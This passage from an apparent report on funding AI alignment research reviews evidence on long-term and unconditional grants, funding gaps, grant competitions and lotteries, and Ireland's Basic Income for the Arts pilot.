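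The evidence for a change in topics is also mixed. The simpler comparison found no statistically significant difference in the age of keywords. The other methods found one, but Ricón puts it at about 0.027 years, or ten days. The change in each scientist's own keywords is more convincing. HHMI investigators' keywords overlapped with their earlier ones about 18% less than the comparison group's did.

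An HHMI appointment probably increased the number of top papers, but by much less than 96%. An effect of 43% would still be large, and the unadjusted figures are consistent with a smaller effect, or with better selection and no effect. Nobody can say how much of any increase came from security, because HHMI also spends about $1 million a year on each investigator and the appointment is a great honour. HHMI laboratories trained about five times as many future winners of early-career prizes as those in the comparison group, perhaps because talented students wanted to work there. Better students would have produced better papers even if the appointment had lasted only three years.

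HHMI supports only about 250 people, and according to Ricón, Azoulay himself doubts that the approach could work on a much larger scale. Even the least successful scientist in the HHMI group had a top-5% paper before appointment. Most newcomers to alignment research have no comparable record, so the study is better evidence about giving longer support to the field's few established researchers than about what a fund should offer its typical applicant.

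### The NIH's own awards for people

The NIH Director's Pioneer Award, which began in 2004, pays about $700,000 a year for five years. Applicants submit their record and a broad summary of their plans. Winners must spend at least half their time on the research.

Nintil describes an evaluation of the first 35 winners, from 2004 to 2006. The evaluators compared them with matched R01 holders, randomly chosen R01 holders, HHMI investigators and unsuccessful finalists for the award. They counted citations and asked 94 experts to rate the researchers' best papers for impact and innovation.

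Overall, Pioneers did about as well as HHMI investigators, followed by the finalists, the matched R01 holders and the randomly selected R01 holders. About half of the Pioneers' papers appeared in the top 1% of journals, compared with 30% for the matched group. The experts rated a Pioneer at the lower quartile of that group about as highly as a matched researcher at the upper quartile of theirs.

The finalists are the most useful comparison because they almost won. But they had slightly fewer citations than the winners before the award, and some may have proposed safer projects. The selectors wanted work that nobody else would pay for, and turned down some excellent applicants because other funders were likely to support them. Some of the winners' advantage could therefore come from their ideas rather than the award, and the evaluators did not measure the quality of those ideas.

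HHMI investigators can usually expect well over ten years of support, while Pioneers get five with no renewal. Yet the experts rated the HHMI investigators' work only somewhat higher. Either the benefit of security levels off after about five years, or differences between the two groups hid a larger benefit from the extra years.

The award looks worse once its cost is included. An average R01 costs a little less than half as much, so the NIH could have funded slightly more than twice as many R01s with the same money. Those projects would have produced about twice as many papers, and usually more citations in total. The Pioneers' most-cited papers attracted more citations than those from a random set of R01s, but Ricón found no figures for top papers per dollar. A funder choosing between the two would have to decide whether a few outstanding papers are worth more than a larger number of useful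 ones.

In an earlier evaluation, 21 Pioneers described how their projects had gone. Seven had changed their plans and six thought their research had failed. The failures are a good sign, since a programme meant for risky work should have some. But there is no matching figure for R01 holders, so it isn't clear that Pioneers failed more often than they did.

In 2015 one of the NIH's institutes introduced a cheaper kind of flexible grant, the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA). It lasts about 30% longer than the institute's usual grants and lets researchers change direction as opportunities arise, but it provides 10% to 20% less money in total. Some researchers welcomed this trade-off, while others feared they would have to lay off staff.

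In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) considered MIRA as a case study but judged the NIH's rollout too complicated for a formal analysis. Their study therefore describes the terms of the exchange and does not measure MIRA's effect on the research.

Other funders have missed opportunities to learn from such awards. The NIH employs about 1,200 senior scientists in its own laboratories and covers their salaries for life. Azoulay and a colleague wrote in 2020 that they knew of no evidence comparing this arrangement with grants to outside scientists. Canada's seven-year Foundation Grants took up about a sixth of its main health research budget. Canada ended them because the money was unequally spread between men and women, subjects and institutions. Ricón found no analysis of whether the grants had produced better research.

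### Stable funding in Japan

All the American evidence comes from small groups of unusually successful people. A broader comparison is possible in Japan, where professors have traditionally received some research money without competing for it. Universities pass on a government allowance to each small research group, usually led by a full professor. In the early 2000s this block funding was worth roughly $25,000 a year per group. Researchers could also compete for project grants.

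*Funding model and creativity in science*, by Wang, Lee and Walsh, compares the novelty of papers from competitively funded projects with that of papers from other projects. It counts a project as competitively funded if at least a quarter of its money came from outside the researchers' own institutions. Wang, Lee and Walsh took papers that Japanese researchers had published between 2001 and 2006 and asked an author of each where the project's money had come from. Of the 7,652 people they contacted, 27% replied. The analysis covers 1,399 professors of all ranks.

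Like Tripodi and colleagues, Wang and colleagues measured novelty by looking at which journals a paper cited together. Suppose one journal appears in 1% of all the pairs of journals that papers cite in a year, and another appears in 2%. If there are a million pairs, chance alone would put these two together 200 times. If they appear together only 50 times, the combination is a quarter as common as expected. Wang and colleagues scored each paper on its rarer combinations, with higher scores for more unusual ones.

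They had expected competition to make research more conventional. Instead, competitively funded papers were slightly more novel overall, with scores 0.35 points higher on a scale where the standard deviation was about 2.1. The results differed sharply between groups, however:

| Researchers | Novelty of competitively funded papers, compared with block-funded ones |
|---|---|
| Associate and full professors | 0.60 higher |
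| Assistant professors | 0.34 lower |
| Men | 0.40 higher |
| Women | 0.55 lower |
| At the seven leading national universities | 0.89 higher |
| At other universities | 0.25 higher |

The differences by rank and gender were statistically significant, but the difference between universities was not. The result for women is fragile, because women led only 5% of the papers and the gender difference was not significant under other definitions of competitive funding.

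Junior researchers' work was no less novel than senior researchers' on average, so the pattern can't be explained simply by junior researchers having less original ideas. It may arise because reviewers accept unusual proposals from established researchers but want safer ones from everyone else, or because junior researchers who win a grant feel they must deliver exactly what they promised.

Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by asking whether each project had gone as planned. If it had, they reasoned, the grant could not have changed its course, so any difference in novelty must come mainly from which projects won money. About 63% of projects had largely followed the plan. Among these, the disadvantage of competitive funding for junior researchers, relative to senior ones, was 0.79 points, compared with 2.06 points among projects that had changed course. That suggests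 both explanations are partly right, though Wang and colleagues described the assumptions behind this test as perhaps heroic. Projects can change course for many reasons, and a grant can also keep a project conventional to the end.

In Japan, established researchers wrote more novel papers with competitive grants, while beginners wrote more with block funding, which they hadn't had to compete for. These results cast doubt on the common compromise of giving established researchers freedom and making beginners compete for project funding. However, novel papers aren't necessarily good ones, and block funding also came with the supervision of a full professor, who may have decided how to use it.

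### What scientists would do with freer money

Few funders have tried very long grants, which is one reason the evidence is so limited. Myers and Tham looked at about 222,000 grants to large American universities between 2000 and 2012, leaving out those above $2 million or longer than ten years. Fewer than 1.5% lasted more than six years and were worth less than $1 million, the kind of grant that might support a single alignment theorist.

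Myers and Tham therefore asked professors about hypothetical grants. They emailed 131,672 people at about 150 American institutions in 2022 and 2023, and analysed 4,175 responses. Each professor imagined receiving a grant for any research project, with a randomly chosen value between $100,000 and $2 million and a length between two and ten years. The professors then picked two changes from a list of five, choosing the most important ones the grant would allow them to make.

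| Change | Share who chose it | Effect of doubling the length | Effect of doubling the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge existing projects | 61% | no clear effect | up 1.8 points |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | no clear effect | up 1.2 points |
| Work faster | 36% | down 3.9 points | down 1.7 points |
| Pursue less related projects | 33% | no clear effect | down 1.1 points |
| Improve accuracy | 17% | no clear effect | no clear effect |

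The effects of money on risk and on less related projects could be due to chance, given the number of effects tested. On average, longer grants made professors less concerned with speed but no more willing to take risks.

Doubling the length of a grant raised the chance that professors chose riskier projects by about 7 percentage points more for those with tenure than for those without it. Myers and Tham suggest that a longer grant encourages risk only when the researcher also has a secure job or an established reputation. Someone who faces a tenure decision in three years can't safely start a ten-year project that might fail, even with the money to pay for it.

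This seems to conflict with the evidence from Japan, where junior researchers had the most to gain from stable funding. But until reforms that began around 2000, junior academics in Japan did not risk unemployment the way Americans seeking tenure do. They had to compete for promotion, but many already had permanent jobs. Both results fit the idea that flexible research money encourages unusual work when the researcher's job is also secure.

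Independent alignment researchers often live on their grants. A longer grant therefore gives them job security as well as research time, and could have a larger effect than the survey found. But when it ended, a researcher with no reputation would still have to find another job.

A second question tested how much professors valued having longer to spend a grant. An anonymous donor offered them a short grant and a longer one, and they said how large the longer one would need to be for the two to be equally appealing. The short grant averaged about $782,000 over three and a half years, and professors were willing to accept about $607,000 instead if they could spend it over eight years.

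Myers and Tham described these preferences with the formula *A*<sup>γ</sup>*D*<sup>1−γ</sup>, where *A* is the total amount of money, *D* is the number of years and γ is the weight on money. They estimated γ at about 0.77, which means professors valued a 1% increase in money as much as an increase of more than 3% in time. At the average grant, a professor would give up about $57,000 for an extra year. The formula implies that making a grant 30% longer would make up for a cut of about 8%, which is less than the 10% to 20% cut under MIRA. But MIRA also offered more flexibility and less paperwork, which the formula does not include.

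Researchers may still value security. The longer grant in this question came with no extra money, so choosing it meant having less to spend each year. For Wentworth in 2021, that would have meant stretching his $90,000 over two years. Supporters of funding security usually want the same annual payments to continue for longer, which increases both the total money and the time.

Professors who placed more value on longer grants tended to need less money for their work, dislike risk more or find it harder to raise funds elsewhere. Many alignment theorists fit that description. A funder that offered smaller but longer grants would probably attract more applicants of this kind, and Myers and Tham think such changes in who applies matter more than changes in how any one person works. They calculated that receiving a MIRA grant instead of an R01 would change a researcher's chance of choosing any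 given strategy by only about 1 percentage point.

A survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a programme that made rapid awards for Covid-19 research from 2020, seems to show a much bigger effect. In it, 78% said they would change their research significantly if they no longer had to satisfy funding agencies. Some said they would be more ambitious, move to new topics or test ideas that others thought unlikely to work.

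Scientists in the Fast Grants survey imagined being free of all their funders' demands, whereas every professor in Myers and Tham's survey imagined money for any project, with only the amount and duration varying. More than half of these professors said they would pursue riskier projects, but the survey included no restricted grant for comparison, so it can't show how much the freedom contributed. Freedom to choose the work may matter much more than a few extra years of funding.

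Both surveys record intentions, and people may overestimate how much their funders limit their research. When evaluators surveyed unsuccessful applicants for the Pioneer Award, 80% said they had pursued at least part of their proposed research, using other grants or working without funding, but only 24% had pursued all of it.

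## What do grants, gaps and competitions do to researchers?

Most applicants who were refused a Pioneer Award carried on with part of their research. If that is typical, winning a grant may change less than its size suggests. Economists have studied how researchers are affected by winning a grant, waiting for a late one, and spending weeks of each year applying. These effects matter regardless of how much freedom a grant gives.

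### Winning and losing

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, examined all applications for R01 grants that the NIH received from 1980 to 2000. Reviewers score each application, and the NIH mostly funds the best-scoring ones until the money runs out, so applicants who narrowly won a grant can be compared with those who narrowly missed one.

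Winning an R01 grant of roughly $1.7 million led to only one extra paper over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Without the grant, these scientists would have published about 14 papers. Jacob and Lefgren attribute the small effect to the many funders available to biomedical researchers, since those who narrowly missed an R01 mostly found other money. The study therefore mostly compares R01 winners with scientists who had other funding.

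The study measures what one scientist gains by narrowly winning a grant, so $1.7 million isn't what the NIH pays for each paper. When a rejected applicant gets money from another funder, that money is no longer available to somebody else, who may never appear in the data. The gain from narrowly winning can therefore be close to zero even if the system as a whole would collapse without the NIH.

Studies of early-career awards have found similar results. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* compared winners of medical awards in Britain with unsuccessful applicants, weighting the two groups to make them more alike. Winning had no statistically significant effect on papers or citations, but it greatly increased the research income people raised afterwards, especially for projects they led themselves.

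*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* also found no effect on the papers or citations of young medical researchers in Russia. The other studies it reviewed gave widely varying estimates, and none had assigned grants at random. In one study of physicists, the winners' output rose by six papers more than the losers' over four years.

More money seems to produce more papers, but not better ones. According to *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, the average citation impact of a lab's papers hardly changes with its funding. Labs with more money have more highly cited top papers, but they also had them before the money came, which looks like a selection effect.

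Grants had a far larger effect in the former Soviet Union, where scientists had almost no other source of funding. Public funding for science collapsed after 1991. The average Russian wage in 1993 was about $26 a month, and some scientists received $7 a month or less. That year a foundation set up by the financier George Soros gave $500, about a year's salary, to more than 26,000 scientists.

*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) used the foundation's simple rules to measure the effect. Applicants needed three papers in recognised journals between 1988 and 1993, a low income, and a signed statement that they intended to spend most of 1993 on their research. Anyone who met these conditions got the money automatically, and nobody checked what they did with it, so in practice it was close to an unconditional grant.

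If two physicists each published two papers in 1992 and a third in either 1988 or 1987, only the one with the 1988 paper qualified for a grant, although they were probably equally good. Some eligible people never applied, and a few who seemed ineligible got a grant, so Ganguli estimated the effect of a grant from the jump at the 1988 cutoff in the chance of receiving one.

The grant more than doubled the number of papers that scientists near the cutoff published. It also kept people in science, particularly outside Moscow. Moscow had higher wages, more jobs outside science and more alternative funding, so $500 did less to keep people in research there, though it seems to have stopped some from emigrating. In the 2017 version of the paper, Ganguli reports that the effects were long-lasting.

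The doubling overstates how much harder or better anyone worked. Ganguli counted people as having left science if they published nothing, so part of the increase comes from people who would otherwise have stopped. The scientists also published little to begin with, which makes a small increase look large as a percentage. For someone who had published three papers in the previous five years or so, one more over a similar period would be an increase of a third, while for Jacob and Lefgren's scientists it was 7%. The Soviet grants were small, though, at $500 each.

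A grant's effect therefore depends on what the researcher would do without it. NIH applicants usually have a university post and other agencies to try. The Kagoshima developer went back to software after two funders turned him down, so he is more like the Soviet scientists. Independent alignment researchers are probably also closer to the Soviet scientists, but more like those in Moscow than those in the provinces. Most could earn good money doing something else, so a small stipend may not be enough to keep them.

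Researchers with strong records are more like the NIH applicants. If a fund turns them down, another funder or an AI company may well pay for their work, in which case the refusal mainly changes who employs them. The same money would make more difference to someone equally able who has no other offer. Unfortunately, someone whose work isn't good enough would probably have no other offer either.

### When the money comes late

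Even researchers whose grants are renewed can suffer if the money is late. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied R01 grants that the NIH renewed. About a fifth of these had a gap of more than 30 days between the old funding and the new, and half of those gaps lasted longer than 88 days. Common causes were Congress passing the federal budget late and reviewers asking for a revised application.

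Tham and colleagues used payment records from 33 universities to find everyone who worked in the affected labs, then followed them through tax and census records. They compared people in labs that had a funding gap with people in labs whose money arrived on time. Every grant in the study was eventually renewed. Among labs with one R01, the interrupted labs had published more before the gap, about 12 papers a year compared with 9 in the others.

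The table shows the effects over the next five years in labs that had only one R01.

| Group | Increase in the chance of having no US earnings | Share of that increase due to people missing from the 2020 US census | Change in pay for those who kept working in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3.0 points | about half | down 20% |
| Graduate students and postdocs | 6.1 points | about 70% | down 20% |
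| Other staff | 2.6 points | about 40% | down 34% |
| Faculty | no clear effect | – | no clear effect |

In labs without a funding gap, the share of people with no US earnings rose from about 4% just before the grant expired to about 12% five years later. A gap added three percentage points, making the rise more than a third larger. Of the people with no US earnings, those missing from the census had probably left the country, while the others may have been retired, looking after children or out of work.

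Most of those who stopped earning in the US also seem to have left research. People who published nothing in a given year made up about 87% of the increase in those without US earnings, and 96% among graduate students and postdocs. Some of the technicians and other staff may rarely have published before, so a lack of publications is weaker evidence that they left research.

The gaps had a more temporary effect on university employment. The chance of working at an American university fell by 5 percentage points at first, but within about two years people from the uninterrupted labs had left at the same rate. For many people, a gap just made them leave sooner than they otherwise would have. Since pay fell, the gaps did not usually push people into better jobs.

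Two comparisons suggest that security explains who was hurt by a funding gap. In labs with more than one R01, a gap in one grant had no effect on anyone's employment. In labs with a single R01, faculty were largely unaffected, while people on temporary contracts lost jobs and pay. Faculty are also older and more settled, which could explain part of that difference, but not why students and postdocs in the better-funded labs were unaffected.

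Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. People start looking for other work early in a gap because they don't know how long it will last or whether the grant will be renewed. One of the six lab heads Tham and colleagues interviewed had a technician who took another job before the money arrived. Another said that a union contract required the university to warn staff six months ahead if their funding was not secure. The rule gives staff useful notice, but when a grant decision comes late, the warnings can unsettle a lab even if the money then arrives on time.

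Covering these gaps would not cost much. The typical lab with one R01 spent about $13,900 a month on pay, so an 88-day gap would cost about $40,000. Interrupted labs averaged between eight and nine members, so a 3-point effect means about one extra person without US earnings for every four gaps. Preventing one such case would cost around $160,000, most of which would also buy useful work, since the labs would have their staff for three more months. The lab heads said universities offer some bridge funding, but usually too little to avoid losing people.

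An independent alignment researcher on a stipend is in a weaker position than a postdoc in one of these labs, because the researcher has only one grant and no university's support. The applicant who wrote twice to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and heard nothing for months faced the same uncertainty. A second funder whose grant ends on a different date would help. So would a decision well before the first grant runs out, which would give researchers more security without more money.

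### Paying scientists to change topic

Funders also use grants to steer research, by inviting proposals on subjects they think scientists are neglecting. Myers (2020) studied this practice at the NIH in *The Elasticity of Science* and found that it takes a substantial amount of money to get a scientist to change topics even marginally.

To shift a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation, which Myers called a qualitatively small difference, a funder had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies an increase from about $330,000 to about $1.3 million a year. The figure comes from the abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The published abstract omits it, so it is best taken as a rough guide.

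Scientists mostly respond to funding calls that are close to what they already do, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study. A biologist who changes subject has to learn a new literature, perhaps buy equipment and retrain staff, and compete with people who have worked on the new subject for years.

Calls for proposals change what the winners study, at least for a while. In LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers described a comparison of scientists with equally good proposals but different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. Myers suggested that a lasting change of focus might take much larger sums.

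Myers also found that more productive scientists go after targeted grants, and that this may more than make up for the extra cost of getting them to switch topics. A funder with good reasons to want work on a particular question can get it this way, but should expect to keep paying if it wants the work to continue.

The Fields medallists seem to contradict this, since a quarter of their papers after the medal were in distant fields and nobody had paid them to move. But they chose where to go, and researchers with enough security may make large changes of direction for their own reasons yet still need a lot of money to move in a direction someone else has chosen. Mathematicians and alignment theorists also have no laboratories to re-equip, so changing topic is probably easier for them than for a biologist.

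This affects funders that invite proposals on alignment, as UK AISI has done. A call for proposals can't easily turn an established professor in another field into an alignment researcher. It will mostly attract people already doing related work, and some of them will return to their old questions when the grant ends. Paying newcomers may be cheaper, because they have less invested in another subject. If most researchers stay close to what they already do, even funders that set no topic largely decide what gets studied when they choose whom to fund.

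### The cost of competing

Writing proposals takes time away from research. Gross and Bergstrom (2018), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, cite a large survey which found that faculty at leading American universities spent 8% of their working time preparing grant proposals, or about four weeks a year. That was 19% of the time they had for research.

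Gross and Bergstrom used the economic theory of contests to estimate how much of a grant programme's value is lost to the effort of writing proposals. In their model, researchers have projects that vary in scientific value, and each decides how much work to put into a proposal. Good ideas are easier to write good proposals for, so funders can use proposals to identify the best projects. Part of the effort is useful to the researcher because writing a proposal helps to sharpen the idea, but the rest is lost to science.

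If reviewers rank the proposals perfectly, all the winners write proposals of the same standard, and for the winner with the weakest idea, the grant is only just worth the work of applying. If the standard were any lower, someone with a slightly worse idea would find it worthwhile to write a better proposal and take that winner's place. Winners with better ideas reach the standard with less work, and the work they save is what science gains.

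As the number of grants falls, the weakest winning idea gets closer in value to the best one. When a very large number of applicants compete for one grant, their combined effort uses up the grant's entire value.

The next table applies the model to Gross and Bergstrom's illustrative numbers. The best project is worth 1, the worst is worth 0.25, poor ideas are more common than good ones, and researchers recover a third of their effort. The last column adds a private benefit of 0.25 from winning, such as prestige or promotion, with no scientific value.

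| Share of researchers funded | Average value of a funded project | Research lost to proposals, per grant | Net gain per grant | Net gain if winning also brings a private benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | –0.04 |
| 5% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.11 | –0.13 |

A more selective competition funds better projects but wastes even more effort. If winning also benefits researchers privately, the programme can do more harm than good, because they work harder to win while the same projects get funded.

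Gross and Bergstrom did not base their numbers on data, so these figures illustrate how the model works and are not estimates of real losses. Real reviewers also make mistakes. In the model, such mistakes reduce losses when grants are scarce, because researchers have little reason to keep polishing a strong proposal if reviewers can't tell it apart from another strong one.

Two attempts to reduce applicants' workload support the model's main idea, that effort depends on the prize and the number of winners, not on the form of the application. In 2014 an Australian health research funder halved the length of its applications, and researchers then spent more time on them. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation asked for short preliminary proposals first, but this did not meaningfully reduce the total work, and they dropped the requirement.

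The model also fits the little that is known about alignment grants. In 2021, when the Long-Term Future Fund had more money than good projects, Wentworth could write an application in a day. UK AISI later funded about one application in 13, and the model predicts that applicants will do much more work for each grant at that rate. They can reuse some of that work by sending the same idea to several funders, which in effect raises their chance of success.

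Insecurity should make this waste worse. Gross and Bergstrom added a private benefit of winning to represent promotion and prestige, but for someone who lives on a stipend, it also includes being able to pay the rent. Researchers with a secure salary would have less reason to put extra weeks into a proposal. Carey left this benefit of funding security out of his argument about saving time on applications, because he counted how many applications people write and not how hard they compete.

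### Lotteries and equal shares

A partial lottery is one way to reduce this waste. Reviewers decide which proposals are good enough, and the funder draws the winners from those at random. Applicants have less reason to work on their proposals because they only have to reach the qualifying standard, and qualifying earns them only a chance of a grant.

Gross and Bergstrom proved that the net gain per grant in such a lottery depends only on what share of researchers qualify. With the numbers above, if a funder can support 15% of researchers, an ordinary competition produces a net gain of 0.18 per grant. Letting 45% qualify and drawing lots among them raises this to 0.28. The average value of a funded project falls from 0.81 to 0.66, but the saving in effort is larger than this loss. A lottery that gives better proposals a higher chance of winning produces a net gain between 0.18 and 0.28.

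By the same reasoning, a funder might do without proposals altogether. Gross and Bergstrom point out that when a competition does more harm than good, the funder would do better choosing researchers at random or dividing the money evenly. They cite a 2017 study in which Vaesen and Katzav asked how much each researcher would receive if governments divided their competitive research funding equally.

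In the example, choosing researchers at random without proposals yields 0.50 per grant, more than any competition in the table, because the average project is worth 0.50 and nobody wastes effort. But if an equal number of people with worthless projects joined the draw, the yield would fall to 0.25, below the 0.28 from the lottery with a qualifying standard. Those people would not enter a competition that required a good proposal, at least if they gained nothing privately from winning.

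Free money is likely to attract opportunists, as critics of alignment fellowships have warned. Gross and Bergstrom's model can't be used to estimate how many, because it assumes a fixed pool of ideas. They recognise that a lottery might also improve the pool by encouraging people with unconventional views to apply. A low qualifying standard, such as the three published papers that Soros's foundation required, keeps out many opportunists without much work for applicants, but it also keeps out newcomers who have not published.

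In a small field, equal shares can also be too little to fund some kinds of research. If UK AISI had divided its £27 million equally among 800 applications, each would have received about £34,000. That might support one theorist for a year on a modest income, but it would not pay for a team or for experiments that need a lot of computing. Guaranteed funding would also attract more applicants, which would shrink each share further. Gross and Bergstrom's model does not consider whether many small grants produce more science than a few large ones.

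When Gross and Bergstrom wrote in early 2019, at least three funders were using partial lotteries to support riskier, more exploratory research: the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany, and the Health Research Council and a technology programme in New Zealand. Gross and Bergstrom knew of no study that had compared the efficiency of such lotteries with that of ordinary competitions, so their case for lotteries is theoretical. The Australian experience does suggest, though, that funders can't solve the problem just by shortening the application form.

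## What do basic-income pilots show about work?

Of all the basic-income trials, Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts pilot comes closest to giving researchers unconditional grants. Artists' work, like research, is hard to judge, and many artists need a second income to keep doing it. In 2022 the Irish government chose 2,000 artists by lottery from applicants who met a low standard, much as in the research lotteries that Gross and Bergstrom modelled. It paid each artist €325 a week for three years without requiring them to produce anything.

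### Ireland's artists

Applicants had to send two pieces of evidence that they were artists or creative arts workers, such as a press review or proof of income from art. Two grant applications rejected by a recognised arts organisation also counted. About 8,200 of the more than 9,000 applicants qualified. Besides the 2,000 winners, the government drew a control group of about 1,000 people and paid them €650 a year to fill in surveys. Both groups answered the same questions every six months from October 2022.

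Feldkircher and O'Donnell (2024), in *Basic Income for the Arts Impact Assessment (First year)*, analysed the answers for the government using difference-in-differences, which, like the HHMI study, compares how much each group changed. For example, between October 2022 and a year later, recipients' weekly hours of work outside the arts fell by 2.0, from 8.4 to 6.4, while the control group's rose by 0.7, from 9.6 to 10.3. The estimated effect of the payment is therefore a fall of 2.7 hours a week.

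The method assumes that without the payment both groups would have changed by the same amount.

After two years, recipients spent 11 more hours a week on their creative practice than the control group, according to the Irish government's *Basic Income for the Arts*. Most of the other two-year figures in the table come from Creatives Unite's *Ireland* (2025), which quotes the official report. The figure for other jobs comes from RTÉ's *How Basic Income for the Arts scheme is a win for all*.

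| Recipients compared with the control group | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Creative practice, hours a week | almost 8 more | 11 more |
| – making work | 3.8 more | 5.3 more |
| – research and experimentation | 2.2 more | 2.9 more |
| Work outside the arts, hours a week | 2.7 fewer | over 3 fewer |
| Finished any new work in the past six months | 7.7 points more likely | 14 points more likely |
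| Works finished in the past six months | 3.6 more | 3.9 more |
| Monthly spending on their practice | €553 more | €250 more |
| Felt depressed or downhearted | 6 points less likely | 15 points less likely |
| Felt anxious | 8 points less likely | 16 points less likely |

These results give little support to the fear that people stop working when nobody checks on them. After a year, recipients had gained only about one hour of leisure a week. The surveys' closest measure of exploration is the extra time for research and experimentation.

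The payment also seems to have kept people in the arts. In the control group, the share who had done no arts work in the previous six months rose from 6% in October 2022 to 13.5% two years later. Among recipients it stayed between 4% and 5.5%. Soros's grants to Soviet scientists had a similar effect.

Artists with a secure income kept applying for grants. About 30% of recipients applied for other arts funding in the six months to October 2023, compared with 36% of the control group, but recipients had also applied less often at the start. Feldkircher and O'Donnell found no statistically significant effect on applications. One recipient told the government's researchers it was liberating not to have to fit every piece into an application. The payment may therefore have changed what some artists made, even if they applied just as often.

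### Problems with the Irish figures

The first-year estimate of eight extra creative hours a week is probably too high, because recipients' own hours rose by only about 4.7. The rest of the effect comes from the control group, whose hours fell by about three. By the second year, the control group's decline accounted for roughly half of the estimated effect on time spent making work.

That decline may be real, since costs were rising and one member of the control group complained of a lack of spaces and money. But the surveys relied on self-reports, everyone knew whether they were being paid, and the government had not yet decided whether to continue the scheme. Artists who wanted it to continue had a reason to report doing well if they were being paid and struggling if they were not. Feldkircher and O'Donnell acknowledge this incentive.

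The first survey also came after people had learned which group they were in. Recipients reported fewer creative hours in it than the control group did, and subtracting this difference makes the effect larger. Without the subtraction, the gap after a year was about 5.7 hours. When Feldkircher and O'Donnell controlled for education, gender, experience, disability and caring duties, the statistically significant effects added up to only about five hours.

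Recipients reported almost eight more hours a week of creative work and one more of leisure, but only 2.7 fewer hours in other jobs. Sleep, housework, care, exercise and volunteering did not change significantly, so about six of the added hours have no clear source. Several small reductions could explain the gap, or recipients may have overestimated how much they worked.

After a year, 99% of recipients and 97% of the control group were still taking part in the study. In *What happens when you give artists free money?*, Sanders and Piggott (2026), two researchers at King's College London, attribute this to the generous payments for completing surveys. They also praise the study's rigour, but they misstate the basic income as €325 a month. It was €325 a week, more than four times as much.

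Refusals at the beginning are a bigger problem. Only 27 people turned down a paid place, while 408 turned down a place in the control group. This could create a selection effect, because those who refused may have been busier or more successful than those who accepted. Difference-in-differences corrects for this only if artists who refused and artists who accepted would have changed at the same rate.

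Nobody judged the quality of the work. Feldkircher and O'Donnell did not treat the number of finished works as a measure of success, because artists with more time may make fewer but better works. A novel and a short song also each count as one work. Recipients' average fluctuated from 8.2 works in the first survey to 13.5 in the second and 9.9 in the third, and the one-year effect was only weakly significant.

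The payment had no detectable effect on the prices recipients got for commissions. This is only weak evidence that the quality of their work stayed the same, because artists with a secure income can turn to work that nobody would commission.

The only evidence on whether basic income changes the direction of people's work comes from interviews. The Irish government's *Recipients of Basic Income for the Arts share their experiences* describes a sociologist's interviews with more than 50 recipients, who reported greater artistic autonomy, as supporters of funding security would expect. But without similar interviews in the control group, it is hard to know how many artists would have changed direction anyway.

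### What the benefits consist of

A study by the consultancy Alma Economics estimated that society received €1.39 for every €1 spent on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts pilot. The Irish government published the yearly accounts behind that figure in *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million*.

| Benefit, 2023–2025 | Value |
|---|---|
| Gains in recipients' wellbeing | €79.9 million |
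| Cultural value for audiences | €16.9 million |
| Extra income from arts work | €21.8 million |
| Change in income from other work | –€19.2 million |
| Tax on the net change in income | €0.9 million |
| Total | €100.4 million |

The net cost was about €72 million, after the government recovered some of the money through taxes and lower welfare payments. Almost 80% of the benefit is the estimated value of artists feeling better. Without it, the return per euro falls from €1.39 to about €0.28.

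Making artists less anxious is a good goal for a government, but a research funder mainly wants research, so it would have to look at the estimated benefit to audiences. That benefit is about €0.24 for every €1 of net cost. The figure is based on estimates of what people would pay to take part in culture, not on any assessment of the works, and it may miss most of the value of a few exceptional works that could take decades to find an audience.

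Sanders and Piggott see signs that the artists were investing in their future earnings. On average, recipients earned over €500 a month more from art, earned €280 less from other work and received €100 less in benefits, leaving them about €120 better off, not counting the basic income. The yearly accounts show a net change in earned income of only about €36 a month per recipient, before any loss of benefits, but they may deduct the extra money that artists spent on their work.

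### When the payments stopped

The Irish government extended the pilot by six months and made the last payments in February 2026. That month it announced a permanent scheme with 2,000 places, again at €325 a week for three years. The scheme limits each person to three years of payments in every six, according to the government's *Minister O’Donovan announces the New Basic Income for the Arts scheme* (2026). The payment will taper off over its last three months. Pilot recipients could apply for the new scheme, but it would not start paying until late in the year.

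An alliance of 65 recipients welcomed the new scheme but said many of them could no longer afford their rent (The Irish Times, *‘Enormous distress’ among current arts income recipients after new scheme announcement*, 2026). They had built their lives around the money, and argued that cutting them off would waste the state's investment and their momentum. The pilot had a known end date, so they had some notice, but they had no way to earn a renewal.

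In October 2026 the government began notifying the first 750 winners. Over 10,000 people had applied, and about four in five will get nothing, according to The Journal's *Four of five applicants for Basic Income for the Arts scheme*. Sanders and Piggott had warned that a permanent scheme might tempt more people to become artists and so change who receives the money. So far the number of applicants has grown only modestly, from about 9,000 in 2022.

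The government kept the lottery, although RTÉ reported that only 14% of respondents to a public consultation preferred random selection. Of the 17,000 responses, 47% favoured choosing artists by financial need and 37.5% by merit or track record.

### Why artists work more when they get free money

Standard economic models treat work as something people do for pay, so free money should make them work less. In the economist David Throsby's work-preference model, artists instead want to spend as much time as possible on art and take other jobs only to cover their living costs.

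Suppose a painter works 50 hours a week and needs $700 a week to live on. Painting earns her $5 an hour and a café job pays $20. She can paint for 20 hours and must spend the other 30 in the café. If someone gives her $225 a week, she needs to earn only $475, so she can paint for 35 hours and work in the café for 15. She still works 50 hours, but her earnings have fallen by the full $225.

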